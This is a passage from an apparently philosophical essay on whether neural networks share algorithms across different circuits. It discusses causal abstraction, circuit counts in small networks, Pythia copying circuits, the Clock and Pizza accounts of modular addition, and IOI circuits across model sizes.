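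The result within each family is more convincing than the result between families. Variants of a model share almost all its weights, so a separately trained model that cannot be told apart from them must resemble them closely. The low score between families is less clear. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in their training text and in how they encode the position of a word, and either difference could make activations harder to translate linearly even if both families follow the same steps of the IOI algorithm. If 0.13 does reflect different algorithms, then the two families are not a case of one algorithm on two circuits, and they cannot support the argument for explaining networks by their algorithms.

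### Translations that fit anything

Both Congruity and causal abstraction depend on a rule about which translations between activations and algorithmic variables are allowed. Without such a rule, any two networks that give the same answers count as running the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva prove this in three ways. First, any two networks with the same outputs share the trivial interpretation that has only an input and an output. Second, one can build a third network that runs both of them side by side and averages their outputs, and each original is then a correct description of the third. Third, if each network has at least one idle part, a contrived enough one-to-one translation can pack all of one network's internal values into the idle part of the other.

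In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show that the standard test has the same problem. When an algorithmic variable is spread over many neurons, researchers first use a reversible map to express a layer's activations in new coordinates, then perform interchange interventions on those coordinates. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of interventions after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Researchers usually restrict the map to a rotation or another linear function, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

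Sutter and colleagues prove that if we drop the restriction, then under fairly weak assumptions we can map any network onto any algorithm perfectly. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. The network then only has to supply information about the input, because a flexible enough map can recover the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's variable itself. Another is that every possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it. The map can then always find a setting that gives the algorithm's answer, and the network only has to turn that setting into an output.

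The subtracting network violates the first assumption. Its first layer is the same for the pairs 0, 0 and 1, 1, so no map can recover the number of ones from that layer, and an algorithm that adds up the inputs can't be fitted to it. Describing the network with such an algorithm would be false, because the network discards information the algorithm needs. Sutter and colleagues think their assumptions are usually reasonable for real networks, where two inputs seldom produce exactly the same activations.

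Their experiments support this. Using non-linear maps, they matched randomly initialised networks to an algorithm for the paired-equality task with more than 80 per cent accuracy. Earlier work with linear maps had found the first layer easier to match than later ones, which seemed to show where the network does its checks, but this pattern disappeared with more powerful maps. They also matched randomly initialised Pythia models to an IOI algorithm with 100 per cent accuracy, though these models had learned nothing about names or stores. The smallest trained Pythia models could be matched to the algorithm as well, even though they cannot do IOI.

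The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which blocks the proof. This assumes that networks encode information linearly, but Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some information is encoded in other ways. A stricter rule would match each variable to its own group of neurons, which rules out the many variables that are spread across a layer. So a restrictive rule may miss an algorithm the network runs, while a permissive one will find algorithms it doesn't run. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and know of no principled way to balance a map's simplicity against its accuracy.

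One result suggests a partial answer. As a Pythia model trains, the map it needs for perfect accuracy on IOI gets simpler. A researcher could therefore fit the same kind of map to the trained network and to a copy with random weights, and count only the difference in accuracy as evidence. This doesn't determine which kind of map is correct, but it discounts accuracy that a powerful map could achieve even on an untrained network. Comparing two networks also requires using the same kind of map for both. If one network matches the equality algorithm through a rotation and the other through a complex non-linear function, that doesn't show that they share the algorithm.

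### Counting circuits in small networks

The second half of the argument, that the circuits differ, is harder to show than it looks. We can easily check whether two circuits have the same parts and connections, but researchers find circuits by searching, and a search of one network may have several correct results.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which returns 1 when its two inputs differ. The network was small enough for them to test every subset of its neurons and connections. They ran each subset on its own, with everything else deleted, and found 85 that still got every answer right, which they called perfect circuits.

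Méloux and colleagues then tried to work out what each circuit computes by looking for logic gates, such as AND and OR, whose values would match the activations of its neurons. The average circuit had about 536 consistent ways to assign gates to neurons, for a total of 45,543 pairs of a circuit and an assignment. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under every intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. Many algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, and another checks whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 such formulas that fit within the depth of their network.

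The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuits with readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit with one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity for each. In a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

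These totals need some care because many of the 85 circuits must overlap heavily. A working circuit may still work with one more connection added, and a count of subsets treats the two as different. Picking the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, and Méloux and colleagues ask why we should dismiss a quite different explanation because it has one more node. Deleting everything outside a subset shows that the subset is sufficient, but not that the deleted neurons were idle while the whole network ran. This matters because Polger and Shapiro's third condition concerns the parts that actually make the network run the algorithm.

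Even so, the counts undermine the common inference that two networks have different circuits whenever researchers find different-looking ones in them. If two networks trained from different seeds each have 85 circuits, the first may also contain a counterpart of the circuit found in the second, and the search may just have found a different one. To establish premise 2, we would need to know that the first network contains nothing like the second circuit, and we can't learn that by comparing two lists of neurons.

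Someone who wants an explanation in order to predict or control a network may be content with any of several that work, so Méloux and colleagues do not conclude that interpretability has failed. They compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. If we insist on a single explanation, they suggest stricter tests, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving a component out. These tests matter for Putnam's argument, which does not need a single explanation but does need a fact about whether two circuits differ.

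### Seventy-five circuits in five language models

Researchers can't count every circuit in a language model, but they can run a search many times and compare the results. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, did this with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their main task, a prompt contains a run of words, some distracting words and then the start of the same run again, and the model has to copy the word that came next the first time. They drew the words from four bands, from fairly rare to very common in the training text, and added a mixed condition. The copying rule is the same in every condition, so a different circuit for rare words would suggest that the model copies them by a different mechanism.

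The search starts with every connection between the model's attention heads and its layers of neurons. It goes through them one at a time, replacing each connection's signal with the signal from a corrupted prompt, where nothing repeats, and deleting the connection if the output barely changes. Running the search on three fresh samples of words for each combination of five models and five conditions produced 75 circuits.

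In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37 per cent of the connections that appeared in either. Two circuits from the same band shared only 39 per cent, so changing the band added little to the difference between circuits. The band did have a statistically reliable effect on which connections the search kept, and in the four larger models the circuits for rare words were bigger.

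Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested the effect of these differences. They started with the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. In Pythia-1.4b this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band the extra connections came from and by 0.733 on the other bands. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by 0.010. Across the five models, the benefit on other bands was 81 to 97 per cent of the benefit on the original band, so the extra connections help with copying in general.

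They also looked for connections shared across the five conditions. Those found in all five recovered only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model and 71 per cent in the smallest. Those found in at least three recovered at least 99 per cent in every model above 70 million parameters. The shared part is largely a known copying mechanism, in which some heads attend to the preceding word and later heads use this to find the earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. In a further test that did not depend on the circuits, they replaced a model's internal state at the final word with its state on a prompt from another band. The four larger models then gave the answer to the other prompt at least 94 per cent of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

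Interchangeable circuits can still perform differently. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92 per cent on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 72 per cent on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits contain most of what the others contain, plus more. In a second task, making a verb agree with its subject, the rare-word circuits were not consistently bigger and the imbalance reversed in four of the five models, which fits their explanation. The main result also held in this task, where connections specific to one band kept 94 to 99 per cent of their benefit on the other bands.

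To check that their method could detect a difference, they built a case where one existed. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. One cue meant the model had to copy from the prompt, and the other meant it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads impaired the copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling neurons did the opposite, which was separate evidence that the rules ran on different parts. The same search and tests then gave the correct result in all six. Circuits for the same rule in different runs shared 79 per cent of their connections, circuits for different rules shared 21 per cent, and the connections specific to one rule were of no use for the other.

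This control is well designed, but it has limits. The two rules were about as different as rules can be, and small transformers trained to keep them apart may be an easier case than a pretrained model with competing mechanisms. The copying test could miss an advantage smaller than 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. The search also gives one result per connection for the whole prompt, so it can't show whether two bands use the same connection at different words, and it doesn't identify the features within each head.

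Most importantly for universality, Bayat Makou and colleagues moved circuits only between conditions within each model, never between models. Each model's weights stayed the same throughout, so if the search found several descriptions of one copying mechanism, there is only one realizer and the result doesn't support Putnam's argument, though the paper's title might suggest one algorithm with many realizers.

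### Which differences come from the search

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why two searches of a model may disagree, and the reasons have different consequences for premise 2.

The search may be unstable, finding different connections each time it is run. In the four larger models, 52 to 79 per cent of a circuit's connections were missing from at least one other run on the same band, and around nine in ten of the connections that appeared in only one band also appeared in only one run. These differences are artefacts of the search, and a researcher can remove most of them by running it several times and keeping the connections that a majority of runs find.

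Alternatively, several small circuits may each be sufficient, as in the XOR network. If two connections can do the same job, deleting either alone has little effect, and a search that deletes one at a time will keep whichever it tests second. The order of testing then determines which connection appears in the published circuit, although the network contains both.

The network may instead contain separate routes that do the same work. That would be multiple realization inside a single system, and a serious example of the more radical sort described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Bayat Makou and colleagues find their results compatible with this but not decisive, because showing it would take experiments that disable several whole circuits in turn.

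The way researchers score a circuit can also hide or create differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any head in the circuit, not just the connections the search selected. This scoring inflated the accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions by 0.22 for the smallest model and 0.85 for the largest. Two networks could therefore appear to share a set of heads sufficient for the task even if the selected connections between those heads could not perform it. The choice of replacement signal matters too. Circuits had a small advantage on their own band that disappeared when the researchers replaced signals with zeros, but this also reduced the larger models' accuracy so much that there was little left to compare.

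None of these tests transfers directly to two networks with different seeds, because a connection in one has no fixed counterpart in the other, so we can't move a circuit across to test it. We can instead measure how much two searches of the *same* network disagree and use that as the baseline. If circuits from two seeds, matched up by the roles of their parts, differ no more than circuits from two searches of one seed, we have no evidence that the networks have different circuits. It would also help to check for a stronger difference, where one network contains a part that no search of the other could find. For example, no search of the subtracting network could find the adding network's g₁, because no unit in the subtracting network distinguishes the pair 1, 1 from the pair 0, 0.

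## Modular addition, where one task has been given several algorithms

Researchers have come closer to reverse-engineering whole networks on modular addition than on any other task, but they have disagreed about which algorithm the networks run. To add two numbers modulo n, we add them and keep the remainder after dividing by n. On a twelve-hour clock, five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, so 10 + 5 = 3 modulo 12. A network trained on this task gives each of the n possible answers a score, called a logit, and we take the highest-scoring one as its answer.

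### The Clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on modular addition to study grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later starts getting new ones right. They worked out from the weights and activations that the trained networks turn addition into rotation around a circle, then checked this by deleting the components the algorithm relied on.

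Each number a gets a point on the circle with coordinates (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πf/n. The whole number f is the frequency, the number of times we go round the circle while counting from 0 to n. To add two numbers, the network has to add their angles, but it has only the coordinates of the points. It therefore uses two identities from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
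sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.

On the twelve-hour clock with f = 1, each hour is 30°. So 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 5 is at 150°, with coordinates (−0.87, 0.5). The identities give (0, 1), the point at 90°, or 3 o'clock. The network then scores each candidate c by cos(w(a + b − c)), so 3 gets a score of 1, while 2 and 4 get 0.87.

With a single frequency and n = 113, a modulus Nanda and colleagues used, the candidates next to the right answer would score 0.998, nearly the same as the right answer. The networks avoid this by adding up the scores from three to eight frequencies.

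### The Pizza algorithm

The identities multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. A transformer can form such products through attention, which multiplies the information it passes on by a relevance score that also depends on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and removed this ability from some of them by fixing the attention, so that those networks could only add the two points together before passing them to their neurons. They called Nanda's algorithm the Clock and the one they found in the fixed-attention networks the Pizza.

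The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. The region around each line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza.

The midpoint of 10 and 5 is (−0.18, −0.18), at an angle of 225°. The midpoint of 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, is at 45°, on the other side of the centre. If we double both angles, we get 450° and 90°, which are the same direction, and it is the direction of 3. ReLU neurons can roughly double an angle because they can compute absolute values, and

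|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

In the simplest version, the network turns a midpoint (x, y) into the pair

|x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2.

For 10 and 5, this gives (0, 0.26). The Clock's result was (0, 1), so the direction is the same and only the length differs. In general, the two algorithms score a candidate c as follows:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

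The extra factor shrinks as the two inputs get further apart on the circle. It is 0 for opposite points such as 1 and 7, whose midpoint is the centre of the circle. The points 2 and 8 have a different sum but the same midpoint, so a single Pizza circle can't distinguish the two sums.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to build two measurements. Gradient symmetricity compares how the scores respond to a small change in a's point and to a small change in b's. In the Pizza algorithm, the responses are the same because only the sum of the two points matters. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of moving a's point depends on where b's point is. Distance irrelevance is the variation in the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the variation among all pairs. A value near 0 means that a − b largely determines the score.

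| | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| How it combines the two points | Multiplies coordinates | Averages |
| Gradient symmetricity | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 100% | 91.4% |

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent overall and to zero for certain values of a − b. The Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the Pizza network's scores when each circle was isolated, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. These figures come from one network of each kind.

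They then trained many networks with a mixture of learned and fixed attention. As the share of learned attention rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed a larger share before they switched. Some networks may have used the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Most didn't fit either algorithm neatly. Among transformers that solved the task, only 34 per cent of the one-layer ones and between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper ones had clearly circular embeddings (the learned points for the numbers).

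If the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms, a small change in architecture is enough to make premise 1 of the argument for the algorithm level false, even with the same training examples.

### Other group operations

Chughtai and colleagues, who distinguished strong from weak universality, looked for one algorithm that covers a much larger family of tasks. The numbers used in addition modulo n form a group, a set whose members combine to give other members and in which every combination can be undone. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards also form a group, since one shuffle followed by another is also a shuffle.

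Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks learn a representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each member a so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network multiplies the matrices for its two inputs and scores each candidate c by the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the member that undoes c. The trace is highest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case.

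In a network trained on the five-card shuffles, two representations accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the scores. The sign representation records only whether a shuffle amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard representation writes each shuffle as a four-by-four matrix. Deleting the standard representation of the combined shuffle ab from the activations raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Replacing the neurons' activations with the exact matrix entries lowered the loss by 70 per cent.

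The algorithm also fitted networks of two architectures trained on seven groups, with four seeds each. But across 50 seeds on the five-card shuffles, networks learned different sets of representations and different numbers of them. The argument for the algorithm level requires one algorithm whose parts depend on the seed, and these results are close to that.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reverse-engineered networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and found a different mechanism, based on cosets. A smaller group divides a larger one into equal-sized blocks called cosets. For example, the shuffles that leave the top card in place form a smaller group, and one of its cosets contains every shuffle that moves the top card to third place. If one shuffle moves the top card to third place and the next moves the third card to fifth,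 together they move the top card to fifth. A network could use facts like this to narrow down the answer without multiplying matrices.

Much of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence is consistent with both accounts. Whether a shuffle moves the top card to third place, written as 1 or 0, equals a constant plus a weighted sum of entries in the shuffle's standard matrix. So a network that tracked only cosets of this kind would also have activations in the directions of the standard representation, and deleting those directions would also ruin its answers.

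Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, built their account on ρ-sets, finite sets of vectors that the matrices of a representation ρ permute. This partly combines the two accounts, because the matrices act on the vectors and each vector corresponds to a coset, the set of group members that carry a chosen starting vector to it. Wu and colleagues checked their account with compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to guarantee the network's accuracy with less computation than trying every input. This is a harder test than checking whether the explanation matches the activations.

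### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the other solutions to modular addition are versions of one abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a problem about remainders into smaller ones. Since 91 = 7 × 13, we can identify a number from 0 to 90 by its remainders after dividing by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be in two lists, called cosets. The first is 3, 10, 17, … and the second is 10, 23, 36, …, and only 10 is in both.

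The theorem is no use for a prime modulus such as 59 or 113, which has no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues therefore loosen the idea of a coset. They start from what they call a simple neuron, whose input before the ReLU is

cos(2πf(a − s)/n) + cos(2πf(b − t)/n),

where s and t are fixed shifts. One group of neurons in Zhong's Pizza network has frequency 15, with n = 59. Each step from one number to the next is 15/59 of a turn, so moving four numbers along is 60/59 of a turn, which takes us once round the circle and leaves us only one fifty-ninth of a turn from where we began. A cosine of this frequency that is 1 at some number is still 0.994 four numbers away and 0.98 eight numbers away, but about −0.03 at the next number along.

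The step size d is the number that gives a remainder of 1 when we multiply it by f and divide by n, provided f and n have no common factor. An approximate coset is a run of numbers that are d apart:

c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d.

When f and n do share a factor, some numbers give exactly the same value, so the cosets are exact again. For example, with n = 66 and f = 11, numbers six apart give the same value.

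The abstract algorithm, which the researchers call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, goes as follows.

1. Take a set of random frequencies, whose number grows with the logarithm of n.
2. For each frequency, give the neurons different shifts, so that they respond to different approximate cosets containing the answer.
3. Add up the scores from all the frequencies and pick the highest.

If a network that adds modulo 59 uses only frequency 15, the right answer c scores 1, and c + 4 and c − 4 score 0.994. Adding frequency 17, whose step size is 7, widens the gap because candidates that nearly tie with c at one frequency usually don't at another. Those two candidates gain only 0.57, while c gains another 1. The next-highest scores are now 1.66, for c + 24 and c − 24, compared with 2 for c.

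McCracken and colleagues also estimate how many frequencies a network needs. Let m be the number of frequencies, so that the right answer scores m. They want it to beat every other candidate by more than δm, with probability at least ρ (here a probability, not a representation) when the frequencies are random. The condition is

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the numerator is 9.45 + 3.22 = 12.67 and the denominator is 2.45, so m must be more than 5.18. Six frequencies are enough, and the right answer's margin is then more than 0.6. For an n a hundred times larger, nine frequencies are enough.

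Six is within the range that Nanda and colleagues found, but this is weak support because ρ and δ are free choices, and McCracken and colleagues don't know which values describe real networks. The derivation also depends on approximations, one of which replaces 1 − cos x with x²/2 and so slightly overstates the gaps. The better test is whether the number of frequencies grows logarithmically with n. It did in McCracken and colleagues' experiments, in feedforward networks with moduli from 3 to 4,999 and in Clock-type and Pizza-type transformers with moduli from 7 to 4,013, including primes and composites.

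Their other tests covered feedforward networks and transformers with one to four layers, over a grid of learning rates and weight penalties with ten seeds at each setting. They fitted sinusoids to the neurons and replaced the neurons with the fitted curves. Over much of the grid, the network still got every answer right. In the later layers of transformers, they had to add a term in a + b to the sinusoids in a and in b. They also examined the embeddings that Zhong and colleagues had left unexplained. In the network they analysed, plotting two directions together gave a circle when they had the same frequency and other curves when they didn't. So a network may look non-circular only because of which directions we plot together.

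Feedforward networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embeddings don't fit the logarithmic pattern. They use every available frequency, which is 56 for n = 113. Adding a layer or a learned embedding reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

### Why training leads to sinusoids

The usual explanation for the sinusoids involves the margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and the highest score among the wrong ones. A network that already gets its training examples right can still reduce its loss by widening this gap. Scaling up the weights would widen it, but training also penalises large weights, so it favours solutions that get a wide margin from small weights.

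McCracken and colleagues recount how this idea developed. Gromov constructed a one-layer network with squaring neurons in which each neuron has a single frequency and every frequency appears. Morwani and colleagues then proved that this solution has the largest possible margin, and Mohamadi and colleagues independently used margins to explain grokking in similar networks. For n = 113, a single frequency gives a gap of only 0.0015 between the scores of the right answer and its neighbours. With all 56 frequencies at equal strength, the right answer scores 56 and every wrong answer scores exactly −0.5, a gap of 56.5.

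This partly answers Kim's question about why different realizers should behave alike, since it traces the resemblance to a common pressure in training. But it predicts 56 frequencies, and networks with learned embeddings have far fewer. The proof also covers only a particular kind of one-layer network, so we can't use it to predict whether a transformer will multiply points or average them.

We also can't predict from the margin which frequencies a network will learn. When n is prime, relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other, so the task favours none of them and the choice must depend on the random starting weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the choice to a lottery-ticket mechanism, in which the starting weights already contain weak versions of the features that training will strengthen. In McCracken and colleagues' networks,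 each frequency appeared about equally often across 100,000 seeds for n = 89.

Sinusoidal features also appear outside feedforward networks and transformers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports them in recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) studies them in networks that add more than two numbers. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) treats the circular arrangement as a pattern that holds reliably across studies of the task.

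### Whether the Clock and the Pizza are the same

A follow-up by an overlapping group, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), makes the stronger claim that Clock-type and Pizza-type networks share an algorithm and also represent their inputs in equivalent ways, and that the Clock as Zhong described it doesn't occur in practice.

Their argument starts from the simple neuron. If each neuron has the same shift for a as for b, its input depends only on the sum of the two points, and the layer forms a disc, as in the Pizza. If the shifts are unrelated, the layer keeps the two points separate and forms a torus, the surface of a ring. Under these assumptions, the first layer can't have the Clock's form.

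They compared four architectures, with 703 networks of each. Two were Zhong's transformers, one with fixed attention and one with learned attention. The others were feedforward networks, one of which receives the sum of the two points while the other receives both points side by side. They also analysed the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had made public. In the public Clock network, two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in a group of neurons with the same frequency, so it had a Pizza-like disc. Among the trained networks, the shifts for a and b mostly matched in every architecture except the side-by-side one, which usually formed a torus.

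This is good evidence that learned attention does less multiplying than the Clock account implies, but weaker evidence that the two types of transformer are the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated Zhong's measurements on all 59³ combinations of inputs and answers and found that neither measurement always separates the types. But their statistics show that the types differ. They used maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For the places where neurons respond most strongly, the discrepancy between the two types was only 0.03, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 between either type and the side-by-side networks. For gradient symmetricity, the discrepancy between the two types was 0.78, which they label a very strong difference. They also found that a few neurons in the learned-attention networks respond to a + b in the way the Clock requires.

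The learned-attention networks seem to be mostly Pizza-like, with some Clock-like computation. The side-by-side networks, which have no attention, do show the profile Zhong and colleagues associated with the Clock, with low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance.

### An algorithm or a family resemblance

McCracken and colleagues define an abstract algorithm as a general strategy that leaves room for different implementations. They compare theirs, the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, to breadth-first search, which visits all the neighbours of a starting point and then all of their neighbours, however the program stores its list of places to visit. But in an appendix they put their algorithm at Marr's computational level.

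The theorem is more detailed than a table of correct sums, which does belong at that level. It has a variable for each frequency that holds the rough position of a + b on that frequency's circle. If we delete frequency 17 from our two-frequency example, the theorem predicts that the network will start to confuse answers that are four apart.

Still, the theorem leaves out the step that adds a and b by combining their points. The Clock and the Pizza count as one algorithm if we ignore this step and as two if we include it, so we face the problem of matching the grain again.

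The claim about approximate cosets is also weaker than it appears. An approximate coset can have any length, and a cosine is positive along one unbroken half of its cycle, so the numbers where it is positive always form an approximate coset. For example, a cosine of frequency 15 is positive at 29 of the 59 numbers. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every sinusoid satisfies their theorem about where neurons activate. The evidence therefore shows that the neurons are sinusoidal and that each responds mainly to one frequency, while the comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is an interpretation of this finding. McCracken and colleagues support the comparison by pointing out that networks trained modulo 66 prefer frequencies that give exact cosets, but they found no such preference in networks trained modulo 91, which also has factors.

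Wittgenstein used "family resemblance" for things linked by overlapping similarities, with no feature common to all. The networks trained on modular addition have more in common than that, since nearly all have sinusoidal neurons that group by frequency and add up their scores. The term better fits McCracken and colleagues' conjecture that coset circuits, exact or approximate, are universal for every group operation. In the card shuffles, a coset is a block with sharp edges, whereas in addition modulo 59 it's a run of numbers to which the neurons respond more and more weakly. McCracken and colleagues haven't tested the groups between these extremes.

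### Fit and intervention

Most of the evidence that networks use the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem consists of fits. Replacing neurons with fitted curves is an intervention, but it shows only that what the curves leave out makes little difference to accuracy, not that the network uses the theorem's variables as the theorem describes. McCracken and colleagues also deleted groups of neurons and added noise to their weights, but they report this for only one network.

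An interchange intervention would test the theorem more directly. We could run a network on one pair of numbers, replace the activations of its frequency-15 neurons with those from a pair with a different sum, and check whether the scores change as the theorem predicts. This could also distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. We could take replacement activations from each of two pairs with the same sum, one whose numbers are close together on the circle and one whose numbers are nearly opposite. The Clock formula predicts the same scores in both cases, but the Pizza formula predicts a much smaller contribution from the nearly opposite pair.

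Interventions don't always settle which algorithm a network uses, either. Chughtai and colleagues correctly predicted the effects of their deletions, but Stander and colleagues still found a different mechanism in networks trained the same way.

### What the unified description misses

McCracken and colleagues estimate the number of frequencies using the Clock's formula, summed over frequencies. The formula has no term for a − b, so it can't describe the weakness of Pizza networks on nearly opposite inputs. Zhong's Pizza network gets every sum right when all its circles are intact, and the unified description accounts for those answers. It doesn't account for which sums get the lowest scores, or which would go wrong first if we removed some circles. Both matter to anyone who wants to compress the network or rely on its confidence.

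Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues might reply that learned-attention networks also depend on a − b, so the omission isn't a difference between the two types. Their evidence partly supports this, since the two types overlap on distance irrelevance. But the side-by-side networks, which they include in the same general account, depend on a − b much less. At least one behaviour therefore varies among networks that supposedly share an algorithm, and to explain that behaviour we need to know how each network combines its inputs.

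The attempts to unify the Clock and the Pizza also create a difficulty for Putnam's argument, because neither account provides a case of one algorithm running on clearly different circuits. If Zhong and colleagues are right, the two transformers run different algorithms. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, they run the same algorithm on much the same representations, which is closer to strong universality than to multiple realization.

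Networks with different frequencies are a possible example of different circuits running the same algorithm, but when n is prime their circuits may differ only in how they label the numbers, though this does affect which wrong answers score highest. The disc and the torus are a better example, because one network merges its two inputs before its neurons receive them and the other keeps them apart. If we describe their algorithm coarsely, both networks run it, and the difference between their circuits affects the margin by which an answer wins but not which answer wins.

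## What recurs across language models of different seed, size and architecture

Researchers can write down every step of a candidate algorithm for a network that only adds numbers. Nobody can do this for everything a language model does, so researchers compare language models on one narrow behaviour at a time. They usually describe a circuit by the roles of its attention heads, such as copying a name, and then look for heads with the same roles in another model. They have compared models that differ in size, amount of training, seed and architecture.

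### Size and training time

Much of this work uses IOI, in which the model has to work out that John gave the drink to Mary. The first account of an IOI circuit, from 2022, described GPT-2 small in three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. Inhibition heads pass this on to the end of the sentence, as a signal against attending to "John".
3. Mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

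Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for this circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium using path patching, a form of interchange intervention in which the change travels only along chosen routes. All the components of the original circuit were active in the larger model, but one behaved differently. GPT-2 small has negative mover heads, which attend to all the names and lower their scores, perhaps to hedge the prediction. The negative mover head in GPT-2 medium attends only to the second "John" and lowers John's score. It contributed more to the answer than any other head.

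Merullo and colleagues then tried a second task on GPT-2 medium. The prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. Of the 32 heads that mattered most, 25 also belonged to the IOI circuit, but the inhibition heads gave a noisy signal and the model was right only 49.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers adjusted four heads to act as they do in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, and later heads changed as the three-step account predicts. This supports the account better than a match of roles would, because the researchers used the account to predict what an intervention would do on a new kind of input. But they tested the prediction on only one model, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium work alike.

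Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied the Pythia models, which share an architecture and training text but differ in size. Each model has 154 saved checkpoints from a training run of about 300 billion words and word fragments. They tested behaviour in models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters and traced circuits in those of up to 2.8 billion. Their four tasks included IOI and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

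Heads with a given role appeared at about the same point in training regardless of model size. Heads that move names, for example, appeared after 2 to 8 billion words. Since all the models were trained on the same text, this timing may reflect how often a skill helps predict that text. Tigges and colleagues connect the timing to the idea that models learn the most frequently useful skills first.

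Individual heads did not always keep their roles. In the model with 160 million parameters, head 6 of layer 4 began moving names after 4 billion words and stopped abruptly at 30 billion. The main successor head in layer 5 raised the score of the next item in a sequence, which helped with years. Late in training, it lost this behaviour just as a head in layer 11 gained more of it. Performance on the tasks stayed about the same.

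To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues first worked out the IOI circuit of the 160-million-parameter model at the end of its training. They then measured three dependencies at earlier checkpoints and in larger models: how far the answer depends on the heads that move and suppress names, how far those heads depend on the inhibition heads, and how far the inhibition heads depend on those that detect repetition. For each dependency,

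score = (effect of disabling the named heads) / (effect of disabling everything that could act at that step).

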